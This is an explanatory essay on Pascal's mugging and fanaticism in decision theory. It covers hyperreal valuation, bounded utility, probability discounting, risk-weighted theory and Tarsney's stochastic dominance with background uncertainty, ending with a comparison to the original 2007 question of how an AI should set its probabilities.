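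He replaces the single infinity with the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include many infinite and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal stands for an endless sequence of real numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … is 5, while 1, 2, 3, … is an infinite number written ω. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, so this sum equals ω. The running totals of 2 + 2 + 2 + … are twice as large, so that sum equals 2ω.

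Ord values the St Petersburg game by multiplying each possible prize by its probability and adding up the results in order of prize size, up to ω. Only the prizes 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute, and each adds 1. The total, L, is log₂ ω rounded down, which is infinite but far smaller than ω. A 50% chance of playing is worth L/2, so the method can rank it below the full game.

The method has some odd features. Adding up the same game toss by toss gives ω instead of L. Doubling every prize gives 2L − 2 instead of 2L, because one fewer prize fits below ω. Some sums have no settled value. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2, depending on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals. Ord discusses several such limitations.

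L is still larger than every finite prize, which is the main problem for a fanatic. Someone who uses Ord's method will still exchange any winnings for a new ticket, so the money pump still works. Ord has weakened the claim that infinite expected values are useless for making comparisons, but he has not removed the preference that the seller exploits.

### Where a bounded agent stops

With bounded utility, no gamble can be better than all its prizes, so this money pump cannot start. But bounded utility makes an agent timid. In the previous section, the agent with utility x / (x + 1,000) refused the devil's seventh trade, however large the prize. If the constant is k instead of 1,000, the agent stops trading once it has a ticket for more than 999 × k years, so a larger constant lets it accept more trades.

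| Constant k | Trades accepted | Years on the last ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 million | 99.4% |
| 1 million | 9 | 1 billion | 99.1% |
| 1 trillion | 15 | 10¹⁵ | 98.5% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 103 | 10¹⁰³ | 90.2% |

The agent would need a constant k of about 10¹³⁸⁰⁰ to keep accepting trades until the chance is only one in a million. So a bounded agent can easily stop at a sensible point in this story. It is harder to find a constant that works well in every case. If x counts lives saved and k is 10¹⁰⁰, the agent will let one person die for a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of saving 10⁶⁰ people, which is just the kind of choice opponents of fanaticism wanted to avoid.

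A low constant causes the opposite problem. Barrett imagines a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a 90% chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. Almost anyone who values new lives would take the gamble. But if k is 100, the certain option scores higher, at 1,000/1,100, or about 0.909, while the gamble scores less than 0.9.

Barrett gives a stranger example, in which you are almost certain that the world contains 10¹⁰ people, but there is a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance that you are the only one. One option adds 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the world is big. The other adds a single life if the world is small. Suppose every 100 million lives halve the remaining distance between your utility and its ceiling of 1. The big world is then within 8 × 10⁻³¹ of the ceiling, so even 10⁶⁰ more lives can add no more than that. One extra life in the small world adds about 7 × 10⁻⁹, or about 7 × 10⁻²⁷ after multiplying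 by its probability. Maximizing expected utility therefore favors a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of adding one life over a near-certainty of adding 10⁶⁰.

Gentler curves raise the population needed for this reversal but do not prevent it. With x / (x + 1,000), it occurs once the big world contains more than about 10²⁴ people.

Russell considers another function, −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of happy lives, which has an upper bound of 0. It avoids the simplest Egyptology objection, because adding a known number of past lives multiplies every option's expected utility by the same factor and so doesn't change their ranking. But if negative values of n stand for unhappy lives, the function has no lower bound. Ten unhappy lives have a utility of −1,024, and 400 have a utility of about −2.6 × 10¹²⁰. An agent with this function avoids fanaticism about gains but is fanatical about losses. It would rather have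 67 unhappy lives for certain than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 400.

Russell also describes a function that has a ceiling and a floor and still satisfies Separability. It gives each region of the universe its own bounded utility and adds the results. The drawback is that once a distant galaxy's utility is near its ceiling, no number of extra happy lives there can make up for a large loss here.

### Ignoring small probabilities

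Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton revived the idea of treating very small probabilities as zero. According to Barrett, Monton suggested a threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion. That threshold cuts off the St Petersburg game after the fiftieth toss and makes it worth about $50.

The simplest version is to ignore each outcome whose probability is below the threshold, so an option's value depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, and a vaccine has a 1% chance of saving exactly a million people. That outcome counts, so the vaccine is worth 10,000 lives in expectation. A second vaccine also has a 1% chance of working, but could save any number from 1,000,000 to 1,000,199, all equally likely. Each of these 200 outcomes has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so all of them are ignored. The second vaccine is therefore worth nothing under this rule, although it is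 just as likely to work as the first and would save at least as many people.

Isaacs objected that ignoring small probabilities conflicts with dominance. Suppose two drugs are identical, except that one also prevents a reaction that kills one patient in a billion. An agent who treats this probability as zero sees no reason to prefer the safer drug, even if it costs nothing extra.

Small risks also add up. Tarsney cites Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson for the point that consistently ignoring them can make a disaster nearly inevitable. An agent who ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would ignore a 1 in 20,000 daily risk of catastrophe, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century would be about 84%.

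Tail discounting is a better version. The agent ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best, sets aside both extremes up to the threshold, and calculates the expected value of the rest. This solves the problem with the second vaccine, because its chance of saving at least a million people is 1% however finely one divides the results. Tarsney adds that the agent can use the discarded extremes to break ties, which satisfies stochastic dominance and gives a reason to choose the safer drug.

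Petra Kosonen showed that agents who discount tiny probabilities can still be vulnerable to money pumps. In Barrett's version, the agent ignores chances of 5% or less and can choose between two boxes. There is a 10% chance that both boxes are winners and a 90% chance that both are losers.

| | Winners (5%) | Winners (5%) | Losers (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

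The agent discards the million dollars as too unlikely, so it values the risky box at $20 and the safe one at $109, and pays a little extra for the safe box. It then learns whether the boxes are winners. If they are, the risky box has a 50% chance of containing a million dollars, which is too likely for the agent to discard. If they are losers, the risky box has $20 and the safe one $10. Either way, the agent pays to swap for the risky box, which it could have had for free at the start.

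In one variant, both boxes are free to anyone who waits for the news. An agent that foresees the swap does no better here, because it knows it would take the risky box if it waited, so it pays for the safe one straight away. Unlike the fanatic's money pump, this one needs only three possible outcomes.

### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) lets people give extra weight to how badly a gamble might turn out. List the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The value of the gamble is

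u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. The function r never falls as p rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, since a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

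If getting nothing has a utility of zero, a long shot with probability ε and prize V is worth r(ε) × u(V). Suppose a donor can either save one life or take a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of saving 10¹⁰³ lives, with utility equal to the number of lives saved. A donor with r(p) = p² values the long shot at 10⁻²⁰⁰ × 10¹⁰³ = 10⁻⁹⁷ and saves the one life. But if the prize grows to 10²⁰¹ lives, the long shot is worth 10 and the donor should take it. Squaring the probability only increases the prize needed. As long as r(ε) is above zero for every positive ε and utility is unbounded, some finite prize will be large enough to make the long shot the better choice.

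The St Petersburg game shows the same pattern. With r(p) = p² and utility in dollars, the game is worth $3. If the prizes are instead $4, $16, $64 and so on, the first term is 4 and every later term adds 3, so the value is infinite again.

A risk-weighted agent can therefore avoid fanaticism in two ways. Its utility function can have a ceiling, or r can be zero for all probabilities up to some threshold, which is a form of small-probability discounting. If r is zero up to the threshold, one within the same distance of certainty, and equal to p in between, the formula gives a version of tail discounting that rounds the extremes instead of removing them. The objections to ceilings and thresholds apply here too. Russell also points out that theories like Buchak's violate the sure-thing principle, which says roughly that if one option is at least as good as another whether or not some event happens,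 it is at least as good before anyone knows whether the event happens. People who follow these theories can therefore regret a choice whatever they learn, even when there are only a few possibilities.

### When the baseline is uncertain

The standard case compares a sure good with a tiny chance of a vast one, but few real decisions take that form. A voter's candidate might have a 50% chance of winning without their vote and a very slightly higher chance with it. Staying at home leaves the result uncertain but guarantees some benefit, such as an hour of television, whoever wins. Tarsney argues that anyone who objects to long shots in the standard case should object to them here too, because the agent is still giving up a sure benefit for a minute change in probability.

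The usual ways of avoiding fanaticism fail. Suppose a research project has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ lives, and the alternative is to save 1,000 people. A tail discounter ignores that chance and saves the people. Barrett then adds an unrelated 1% chance that 10²⁷ lives will exist anyway. That outcome is now too likely to ignore, and the project raises its probability from 1% to 1% plus 10⁻¹⁸. The increase is worth a billion lives in expectation, so the tail discounter now funds the research.

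A bounded agent can behave in the same way. Suppose its utility function is x / (x + 1,000), and humanity will almost certainly reach a total of 10¹² lives, but there is a one in a million chance of a disaster that leaves only 1,000. Adding one life whether or not the disaster occurs raises expected utility by about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, because the extra life adds almost no utility unless the disaster occurs. Cutting the risk of disaster by one in a billion adds 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the agent prefers to cut the risk. Yet when nothing else was at stake, an agent with this same function refused a 1 in 1,001 chance of saving any number of people in favor of saving one for certain.

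Tarsney therefore defines a more general kind of anti-fanaticism. On this view, there is an improvement so large and a probability so small that making the improvement to every possible outcome is always better than shifting that much probability from a worse outcome to a better one. This holds however far apart the two outcomes are and however likely each already was.

This contradicts very weak principles. To keep the table small, suppose the threshold is one in four and there are four equally likely states of the world. Each number in the table is how many times someone has made the improvement.

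| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Option 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Option 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Option 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Option 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each option adds one improvement to the previous option in every state, but takes away five in a single state. A general anti-fanatic must prefer each option to the one before it, from option 1 through option 4, because on their view a one in four chance of any loss, however great, cannot outweigh a sure improvement. But option 4 gives four improvements for certain and option 0 gives five, so they must also prefer option 0 to option 4, which makes their preferences circular.

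With a threshold of one in a million, the table needs a million states and a million steps, but the result is the same. The proof assumes only that preferences should not be circular, that a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, and that every outcome could be at least slightly better. It doesn't assume that value is unbounded or that anyone can measure it. These premises are weaker than those behind the arguments for fanaticism, so this is one of the most secure results in the debate.

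Tarsney does not completely rule out accepting circular preferences. If the threshold is 10⁻¹⁵, the shortest cycle could have 10¹⁵ steps, too many for anyone to exploit in practice. The proof also does not establish fanaticism in the usual sense. Combined with the assumptions that preferences must be transitive and that people must be able to rank every pair of options, it implies only that some tiny shift in probability can outweigh a sure improvement from some starting point, which bounded utility allows.

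### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett calls any theory that rejects fanaticism "moderate" and argues that the theoretical objections to moderate theories are no worse than those to fanatical ones. Barrett concludes that we should prefer moderate theories because they are far more intuitive.

Barrett answers the devil's trades by making the threshold vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, no single reduction of 0.1% seems to make a probability negligible, but enough reductions clearly do. A moderate can therefore accept trades while the probabilities are clearly large enough to matter, and prefer the first ticket to the last, without naming the exact trade at which to stop. This explains why each trade looks attractive, but it gives little help to someone whose decision falls in the vague region.

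To deal with uncertain baselines, Barrett leans towards difference-making discounting, which applies the threshold to the difference an action makes, not to the final state of the world. The research project has only a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of making any difference, so the agent saves the 1,000 people, whatever may happen elsewhere. Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies also become irrelevant, since nothing one does now can change them. But the view violates stochastic dominance, because it can rank one option below another even when the first gives the world a better chance of reaching every level of value.

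Difference-making discounters also have circular preferences, as Pietro Cibinel showed. Suppose again that the agent ignores chances of 5% or less. It starts with a certain million dollars and is offered an extra $50 in exchange for a 5% chance of losing the million. It ignores the risk and accepts. It then accepts the same offer again, which leaves it with $100 and a 90% chance of the million. Finally, it is offered the certain million back in return for the $100. It accepts, because a ten-percentage-point increase in its chance of the million is too large to ignore. If it pays a small fee for each trade, it ends up where it started but with less money.

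Barrett replies that fanatics are also open to money pumps, and that theirs are worse because the seller can charge any finite sum. But the fanatic's money pump depends on a game with infinitely many prizes, while the discounter's uses two possible prizes and three trades, so the comparison favours discounters less than Barrett suggests. Barrett also cannot rely on the discounter's circle of trades being too long to matter, because lowering the threshold doesn't lengthen it. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ and a large enough prize, the agent will still ignore one loss of probability, then another, and pay to reverse both together.

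Barrett's more modest claim is easier to defend. Fanatics face money pumps too, so they cannot reject moderation just because moderates face them. But it doesn't follow that everyone should be a moderate of Barrett's kind. Tarsney thinks people who find fanaticism implausible should instead allow that a rational person may have no settled preference between some safe bets and long shots.

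## The intermediate view: stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

If a rational person may have no settled preference between some safe bets and long shots, a theory still needs a rule against bad gambles. Without one, a rescuer could rationally turn down saving 1,000 people for certain in favour of a 1% chance of saving 1,001. Tarsney relies on stochastic dominance, which forbids choosing an option when another is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. If we ignore the rest of the universe, this rule permits the rescuer's gamble, because only the gamble could save 1,001 people. But Tarsney showed that the rule becomes far stricter for people who are very unsure how much good and bad the rest of the universe contains.

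Tarsney presented the idea at conferences in Lyon and York in June 2018 and released a working paper, *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), in July. In the paper's eighth version, Tarsney (2020) proposed stochastic dominance as a complete theory of choice, on which an option is permissible if and only if no available alternative dominates it. He knew of only one earlier advocate, the economist Charles Manski. Tarsney (2025) proved the two main results in *Expected Value, to a Point*, an article for *Noûs*. In his 2026 monograph, he instead treated dominance as one of several requirements of rationality.

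The rule has unusually strong support. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second dominates the first, even though the first pays more on heads. Making the second ticket pay on heads instead changes nothing important, and it then pays more than the first whenever the first pays anything. Buchak's theory and most other rivals to expected utility theory also satisfy the rule.

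### How the rest of the world affects a gamble

Suppose an option is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. The gamble saves half a life in expectation. Neither option dominates the other, because the gamble is more likely than doing nothing to save two people but also more likely to cause a death.

The world's total value also depends on things the choice cannot affect, such as past people, wild animals and any distant civilisations. Nobody knows how much value all this contains, so a probability curve has to represent it. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty. For any level of total value x, the gamble raises the total to at least x if the background falls short of x by no more than two lives and the gamble succeeds. It lowers the total below x if the background exceeds x by less than one life and the gamble fails.

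Success and failure are equally likely, so whether the gamble raises the chance of reaching x depends on where the background probably lies. The range of two lives below x is twice as wide as the range of one life above it. If the height of the curve never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives, the background is more likely to be in the wider range, and the gamble raises the chance of reaching x. This holds for every x, so the gamble dominates doing nothing.

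Tarsney's first result generalises this. For each possible payoff, he compares the two options' chances of doing at least that well. He then adds up the amounts by which the first option is ahead and, separately, those by which it is behind. In the example these totals are 1 life and ½ a life, a ratio of 2. The first option dominates if this ratio is greater than the largest factor by which the curve's height changes over the distance between the best and worst payoffs. Stretching a suitable curve brings that factor arbitrarily close to 1, and the ratio exceeds 1 whenever the first option has the higher expected value. So with enough background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value becomes stochastically dominant.

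For ordinary gambles, it does not take much background uncertainty for stochastic dominance to agree nearly exactly with expected value. In one of Tarsney's examples, a person is 95% sure that the background lies within a range of 1,000 lives. They can take a gamble that causes one death with probability ½ and saves two lives with probability p. Expected value favours the gamble once p is above 0.25, and stochastic dominance requires it once p is above about 0.2523.

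### Where the requirement stops

Long shots need far more background uncertainty to stochastically dominate a safe bet. Suppose the background follows a Cauchy distribution with an interquartile range of 2,000 lives, so half the probability lies within 1,000 lives of the median. The safe bet saves one life. One long shot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives, and another has a 1 in a million chance of saving 10¹².

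The three bets can be compared by how much each raises the chance of reaching the middle of the background distribution. The safe bet makes the difference only if the background falls short of that level by no more than one life, which has a probability of about 1/(1,000π), or 318 in a million. The background falls short by some amount half the time, and a million extra lives would nearly always make up the shortfall, so the first long shot raises the chance by about ½ × 1/1,000, or 500 in a million. The second raises it by only ½ × 1/1,000,000, or 0.5 in a million.

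The table gives the same calculation for other levels. Each figure is the increase in the chance of reaching that level, in chances per million.

| Level, in lives from the middle | −10,000 | −1,000 | 0 | +1,000 | +10,000 | +1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save one life | 3.2 | 159 | 318 | 159 | 3.2 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of a million | 31 | 250 | 500 | 750 | 968 | 500 |
| 1 in a million chance of 10¹² | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1 |

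The first long shot is ahead of the safe bet at every level, including those not in the table, so anyone who accepts dominance must choose it. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems*, a forum post, describes such gambles as "in some sense guaranteed to be better". This is true only in a limited sense, since the gamble will save nobody 999 times in 1,000.

The second long shot has a thousand times the expected value of the first, but it gives a lower chance than the safe bet of reaching each level from about a million lives below the middle to about 18,000 above it. Neither option dominates the other, so a person may choose either. A bigger prize would not change this. A gamble with a one in a million chance of success cannot raise the chance of reaching any level by more than one in a million, while the safe bet raises the chance of reaching the middle by 318 in a million.

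Tarsney's second result is that, for any given background uncertainty, stochastic dominance does not require choosing a long shot whose advantage depends on a small enough probability. If we repeatedly make a gamble's prize ten times larger and its probability ten times smaller, its expected value stays the same, but it eventually stops dominating the safe bet.

For a very large prize, the threshold is roughly the sure payoff divided by the interquartile range of the background, or 1/2,000 here. The exact figure for this distribution is about 1/1,380, because the condition for stochastic dominance is hardest to meet a little below the middle of the distribution. Unlike Buffon's cut-off, the threshold depends on the stakes and the agent's uncertainty. If the safe bet saved ten lives, the long shot would need about ten times the chance of success. If the interquartile range were a billion lives,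 a chance of a few in a billion would be enough to outweigh saving one person.

Tarsney thinks uncertainty about past humans and animals alone amounts to billions of lives. Dominance then requires many choices that look fanatical, possibly including donating $3,500 to prevent human extinction instead of to save a life. But it does not require the most extreme ones. Any healthy person might conceivably be carrying an undetected pathogen capable of ending humanity. If the future is valuable enough, maximising expected value could require them to wear full protective equipment to work every day. Dominance probably does not, because the reduction in risk is so tiny compared with the burden.

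### What the results assume

For the 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives to dominate saving one life, the background curve must have heavy tails. Suppose the curve is instead a normal distribution with the same interquartile range, so that one standard deviation is about 1,483 lives. Saving one life then raises the chance of reaching at least one standard deviation below the mean by 163 in a million. The 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million lives raises it by 159 in a million, so it no longer dominates.

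The safe bet's relative lead grows further down a thin tail, because most worlds that fall short of a very low level fall only just short. A small sure gain will often lift them to that level, and the extra size of a vast prize makes no difference. With a normal background, however wide, no gamble that might achieve nothing can dominate a sure gain. Even a 99% chance of saving a million people would not dominate saving one person for certain. Tarsney's results need tails at least as heavy as an exponential curve's, whose height falls by the same proportion with each equal step.

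People who care about the whole universe have some reason to hold beliefs of this shape. *Layman's Summary* gives the example of an unexplored part of the galaxy that might contain huge amounts of suffering or happiness. But it is hard to see what evidence could settle the shape of the curve at totals that are almost certainly wrong. If dominance fails only at such totals, dismissing the failure as too improbable to matter means ignoring a very small probability, which is the practice in dispute.

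The results also assume that value is additive, so that the value of the world is the value of what the agent does plus the value of everything else. This assumption fails for someone who cares about average wellbeing. And they assume that the background is the same for every option and independent of how the chosen option turns out.

Independence often fails. In the Egyptian example, the same plant determined both the success of project X and the happiness of people in ancient Egypt. In Tarsney's example of two escape ships, the theory of physics that decides which ship works also affects how many other civilisations exist. A more common case is a person who does not know whether insects can suffer. That doubt affects their estimates of both the background and the value of any project to help insects. The two results do not directly apply in any of these cases.

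### Permissivism and its two rules

Tarsney's monograph combines dominance with what he calls Constrained Permissivism. On this view, a rational person may maximise any bounded utility function that always rises with value. They may also have gaps, where they neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equally good. They cannot be a fanatic in the full sense, because they would be vulnerable to the money pump that uses St Petersburg games. They also cannot be a general anti-fanatic, because that leads to circular preferences.

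Gaps in a person's preferences also create a problem. Suppose someone has no preference between saving ten people and a long shot, and none between that long shot and saving nine people. They might give up the chance to save ten for the long shot, then give up the long shot to save nine. Neither choice goes against their preferences, but one more person dies with no benefit in return.

To deal with this, Tarsney treats preferences as a kind of intention. An official who has decided never to take bribes already intends to refuse one that somebody will unexpectedly offer this afternoon. Similarly, to prefer A to B is to intend not to choose B in a final choice where A is available. Tarsney then proposes two rules for a person's intentions:

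- **Avoidance of Dominated Actions.** If every plan that includes an act is dominated by some other plan still open to the person, they must intend not to perform that act.
- **Avoidance of Dominated Strategies.** A person's intentions, taken together, must not commit them to a dominated prospect.

The first rule protects the rescuer from turning down the ten and then saving the nine, which is worse than saving the ten straight away. Anyone who turns down the ten must therefore intend to take the long shot over the nine, so their first choice fills the gap in their preferences.

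The second rule handles the St Petersburg money pump. Ticket B pays a dollar more than ticket A at every stage, yet a fanatic will pay to exchange B's winnings for a fresh ticket A, whatever B has paid. No single exchange is dominated, because a fresh ticket always has some chance of paying more than the known winnings. But a plan to exchange every possible prize amounts to choosing A over B and paying extra to do so. The rule forbids that plan, so anyone who follows the rule must intend to keep at least one of the possible prizes.

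A person can follow these rules and still come very close to fanaticism. They can rank every pair in any finite list of gambles by expected value, for instance with a utility function proportional to value up to some extremely high limit. They can also leave open the point at which they would stop following expected value. General anti-fanatics have less flexibility, because their preferences can be circular even within a finite list of gambles, and nobody can rationally share all of those preferences.

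The rules do not protect someone who changes their mind between one choice and the next, and Tarsney sees nothing irrational in doing so. He conjectures that the first rule blocks every money pump aimed at gaps, but he has no proof. The rules also have the odd result that a person's past choices affect what they may choose now. Two people with the same values might each face a choice between the long shot and saving nine people. If one has already turned down saving ten, that person must take the long shot, while the other may save the nine.

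Still, this is easier to accept than resolute choice for fanatics, because a person with a gap has no contrary preference to overcome.

Whether rational preferences can have gaps is controversial. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, which Tarsney wrote with Harvey Lederman and Dean Spears, argues against them. If rational preferences must cover every pair of options, permissivism still keeps its main claim, because people could choose among many bounded utility functions, each of which ranks everything.

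### Should unaffected events matter?

Stochastic dominance avoids the simplest version of the Egyptology objection. Adding a known population of a million happy Egyptians to the world changes the value of every option's outcomes by the same amount, so any option that dominated another before still does. The background affects which options dominate only through the agent's uncertainty about it.

In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and gives the mugger a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of delivering 10¹⁸ happy days. Suppose Pascal cares equally about everyone's happy days, and that his background uncertainty has an interquartile range of a billion lives of 70 years, or about 2.6 × 10¹³ days. The threshold below which he may refuse is then about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The mugger's chance is well below that, so Pascal may keep his wallet however much the mugger promises. This answer is attractive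 because Pascal's confidence in the mugger only has to stay below a fixed threshold. If he were maximizing expected value, it would have to fall at least as fast as the promises grew.

But if the interquartile range is a trillion lives, the threshold drops to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and Pascal has to pay. Whether he may refuse the mugger therefore depends on how unsure he is about things like the welfare of prehistoric fish. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* treats this kind of sensitivity to background uncertainty as irrational.

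A defender of Tarsney can answer that Pascal, in this version, cares about the total value of the world, so he has reason to care about the chance that the total is high. The background affects how much each option changes that chance. Anyone unconvinced by this answer can leave the background out altogether. A commenter on the forum post *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* suggests removing whatever the options leave unaffected and then applying a bounded function to the remaining differences. The commenter acknowledges that this violates dominance, which Barrett's difference-making discounting also does. It could lead someone to save one life instead of taking the 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a million.

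Wilkinson's Indus Valley case is a harder test. Someone who relied on dominance alone might have to choose the long shot before the dig while being certain they would prefer the safe bet after it. Tarsney's second rule excludes this. Planning to take the safe bet whatever the archaeologists find leads to the same prospect as taking it now, and the long shot dominates that prospect. The person's plan must therefore allow for the long shot after at least some findings. They can choose it after every finding, as a fanatic would, or they can let the choice depend on the findings, which makes the amount of value in the ancient past relevant after all.

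### How much guidance does it give?

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it "absurd" to say that one option is rationally better than another only when it dominates. Sempere would keep expected value as the main rule and use dominance as a backup where expected values fail, as in comparisons between St Petersburg games. This settles many more choices than dominance alone. But a person who follows expected value whenever it is finite will still exchange any winnings for a new St Petersburg ticket, so the backup does not protect them from the money pump.

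Background uncertainty removes some of the absurdity that Sempere complains of. With the Cauchy background from the table, saving 1,000 people for certain dominates a 1% chance of saving 1,001. But the same background doesn't settle other choices that many people would consider obvious. A person is still permitted to save one life for certain instead of taking a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving eight billion, although the gamble saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Tarsney would reply that real background uncertainty is much wider, enough for dominance to require the gamble.

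Permissivism therefore relies heavily on background uncertainty for guidance, even in everyday cases. Without that uncertainty, a person whose utility for saving x lives is x / (x + 1) could permissibly save one person for certain instead of taking a 49% chance of saving a million. The safe option has an expected utility of 0.5, and the gamble has slightly less than 0.49. The two rules on intentions don't forbid this choice, because neither option dominates the other. To call it a mistake, a permissivist has to appeal to a wide, heavy-tailed and independent background and to an additive theory of value, or add a separate moral principle about how much risk to take with other people's lives.

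## What the formal version gained and what it left out

Tarsney's permissivism, like its rivals, is a view about how an agent should act on probabilities it already has. In 2007 Yudkowsky was asking how a machine should arrive at those probabilities. Both discussions use the example of the stranger who makes an enormous promise, but they differ in most other respects.

| | The 2007 question | The journal question |
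|---|---|---|
| Source of the probabilities | A prior based on program length, updated on evidence | The author of the example stipulates them |
| Is anyone making a claim? | Yes, a stranger who also picks the number | Usually not |
| The agent | An AI that carries out its code | An ideally rational person |
| Cost of reasoning | Computing power is limited | None |
| What counts as an answer | A method that a program could follow without falling for the stranger | A consistent set of principles, or a proof that none exists |

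Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* falls in between. It keeps the mugger, but Pascal states his probability before he hears the size of the prize.

Let p(V) be the probability that a listener will receive a promised amount V, so the promise has an expected value of p(V) × V. Much of the 2007 discussion was about how fast p(V) should fall as V grows. If p(V) is 1/V², for example, the expected value is 1/V, so bigger promises are worth less. Wilkinson's definition of fanaticism instead fixes the probability first and then lets the prize grow, so the size of the prize cannot affect the probability. A fanatic could therefore refuse every mugger, by assigning very low probabilities to big promises, and still accept a tiny known chance of a huge prize.

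### Gambles with known odds

Fixing the probability shows that a better prior would not solve the whole problem. Suppose a project will create a vast number of happy lives if a fair coin lands heads 332 times in a row, and everyone agrees that the prize is real. The chance is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and nobody has to trust a stranger to know it. The leverage penalty and Karnofsky's adjustment work by making large claims less credible, so they cannot help here. Their defenders could answer that nobody should ever be so sure of so large a prize. That may be true, but showing that the choice never arises doesn't settle how to make it.

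Taking the probabilities as given also made more general proofs possible. De Blanc's theorems cover agents that maximise expected utility, have an unbounded utility function and use a certain kind of prior, so an agent can escape by giving up any one of the three. Beckstead and Thomas assume neither expected utility nor a particular prior in their trades with the devil, and they show that any theory that ranks the tickets transitively must be reckless or timid. A theory can therefore have the problem even if it doesn't multiply values by probabilities, which someone reading the blog in 2007 might have blamed.

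The move to moral philosophy also brought new arguments that don't depend on how anyone sets a prior. Yudkowsky's case was already about other people's lives, but most of the discussion concerned programs and priors. Kowalczyk's rescue boat argument, in which the boat gives every islander a better chance of survival, is about what we owe to people. Wilkinson's Scale Independence is plausible for the total value of all lives but implausible for one person's money.

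Small probabilities backed by good evidence also occur outside thought experiments. Tarsney begins with asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide, which hit the Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance of an impact in a given century is about 1 in 1.5 million. That figure doesn't depend on anyone's promise, and a government still has to decide how much to spend on the risk.

### Precise probabilities and perfect reasoners

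Tarsney's monograph openly states the assumptions of the formal approach. Its agent can and should assign a precise probability to each outcome, has no cognitive limitations, and knows all the moral facts that bear on its choice. Tarsney regards this agent as an ideal that real people should in some sense try to approximate.

Such assumptions are normal in decision theory, but they remove much of what made the mugging alarming. If an example supplies the probability, the listener no longer has to decide whether to believe a bigger promise less, and a person can't control the agent just by naming a large number. The money pumps in the journals test whether an agent's preferences can lead it to a needless loss. Yudkowsky's stranger only has to make a claim, whereas the fanatic's money pump requires a ticket with infinitely many possible prizes.

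"Pascal's mugging" also lost these features in everyday use. In 2015 *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* complained of a "bastardized version" that applied the name to any argument combining a low probability with huge stakes. The post's author was interested in the original problem and thought that anyone building an AI to use expected utility would have to solve it. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Pascal's Mugging* notes that some people apply the term to high stakes whatever the probability. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the same forum, argues that the term should not cover risks of one in a million or more, which people routinely insure against.

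This drift started outside the journals. The 2015 complaint was about popular usage and came seven years before Wilkinson's article in *Ethics*. But philosophers also conflated the two problems in their own way. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek observes that people on both sides of the debate about small probabilities assume that fanaticism and muggings must be accepted or rejected together.

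### Believing bigger promises less

Baumann (2009) raised the missing question in *Counting on numbers*, a reply to Bostrom that starts on the next page of the same issue of *Analysis*. Baumann describes a game in which you name a number n, then I name a number m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1. Nobody should agree to go first. Bostrom's Pascal goes first when he gives his probability, 1/n, and lets the mugger choose the prize.

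The forum post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* describes Baumann's remedy as making Pascal's probability depend on how much the mugger promises. The post objects that a mugger with magic could deliver a quadrillion days as easily as ten, so the relevant probability is that he has the magic, which doesn't depend on the number he promises.

The objection overlooks what Pascal can learn from the number itself. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the mugger is honest, once he has named V, are the earlier odds multiplied by

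(chance that an honest magician would name V) / (chance that a liar would name V)

For Baumann's remedy to work at every scale, this ratio has to fall at least as fast as V rises, so a promise ten times larger must be at least ten times more typical of liars, relative to honest magicians. That is believable when the offer goes from ten livres to 20,000, but much harder to believe when it goes from 10⁵⁰ days of life to 10⁵¹, since a liar and a magician might both pick numbers of that size on a whim.

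*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue, but Pascal now refuses to state a single probability before the mugger names a reward. He instead says that if the mugger promises x days of bliss, the chance of receiving them is 1/[10⁶ × (x + 1,000)], so no promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day of bliss. Pascal also guesses that the chance of the mugger promising exactly x days is 1/2ˣ.

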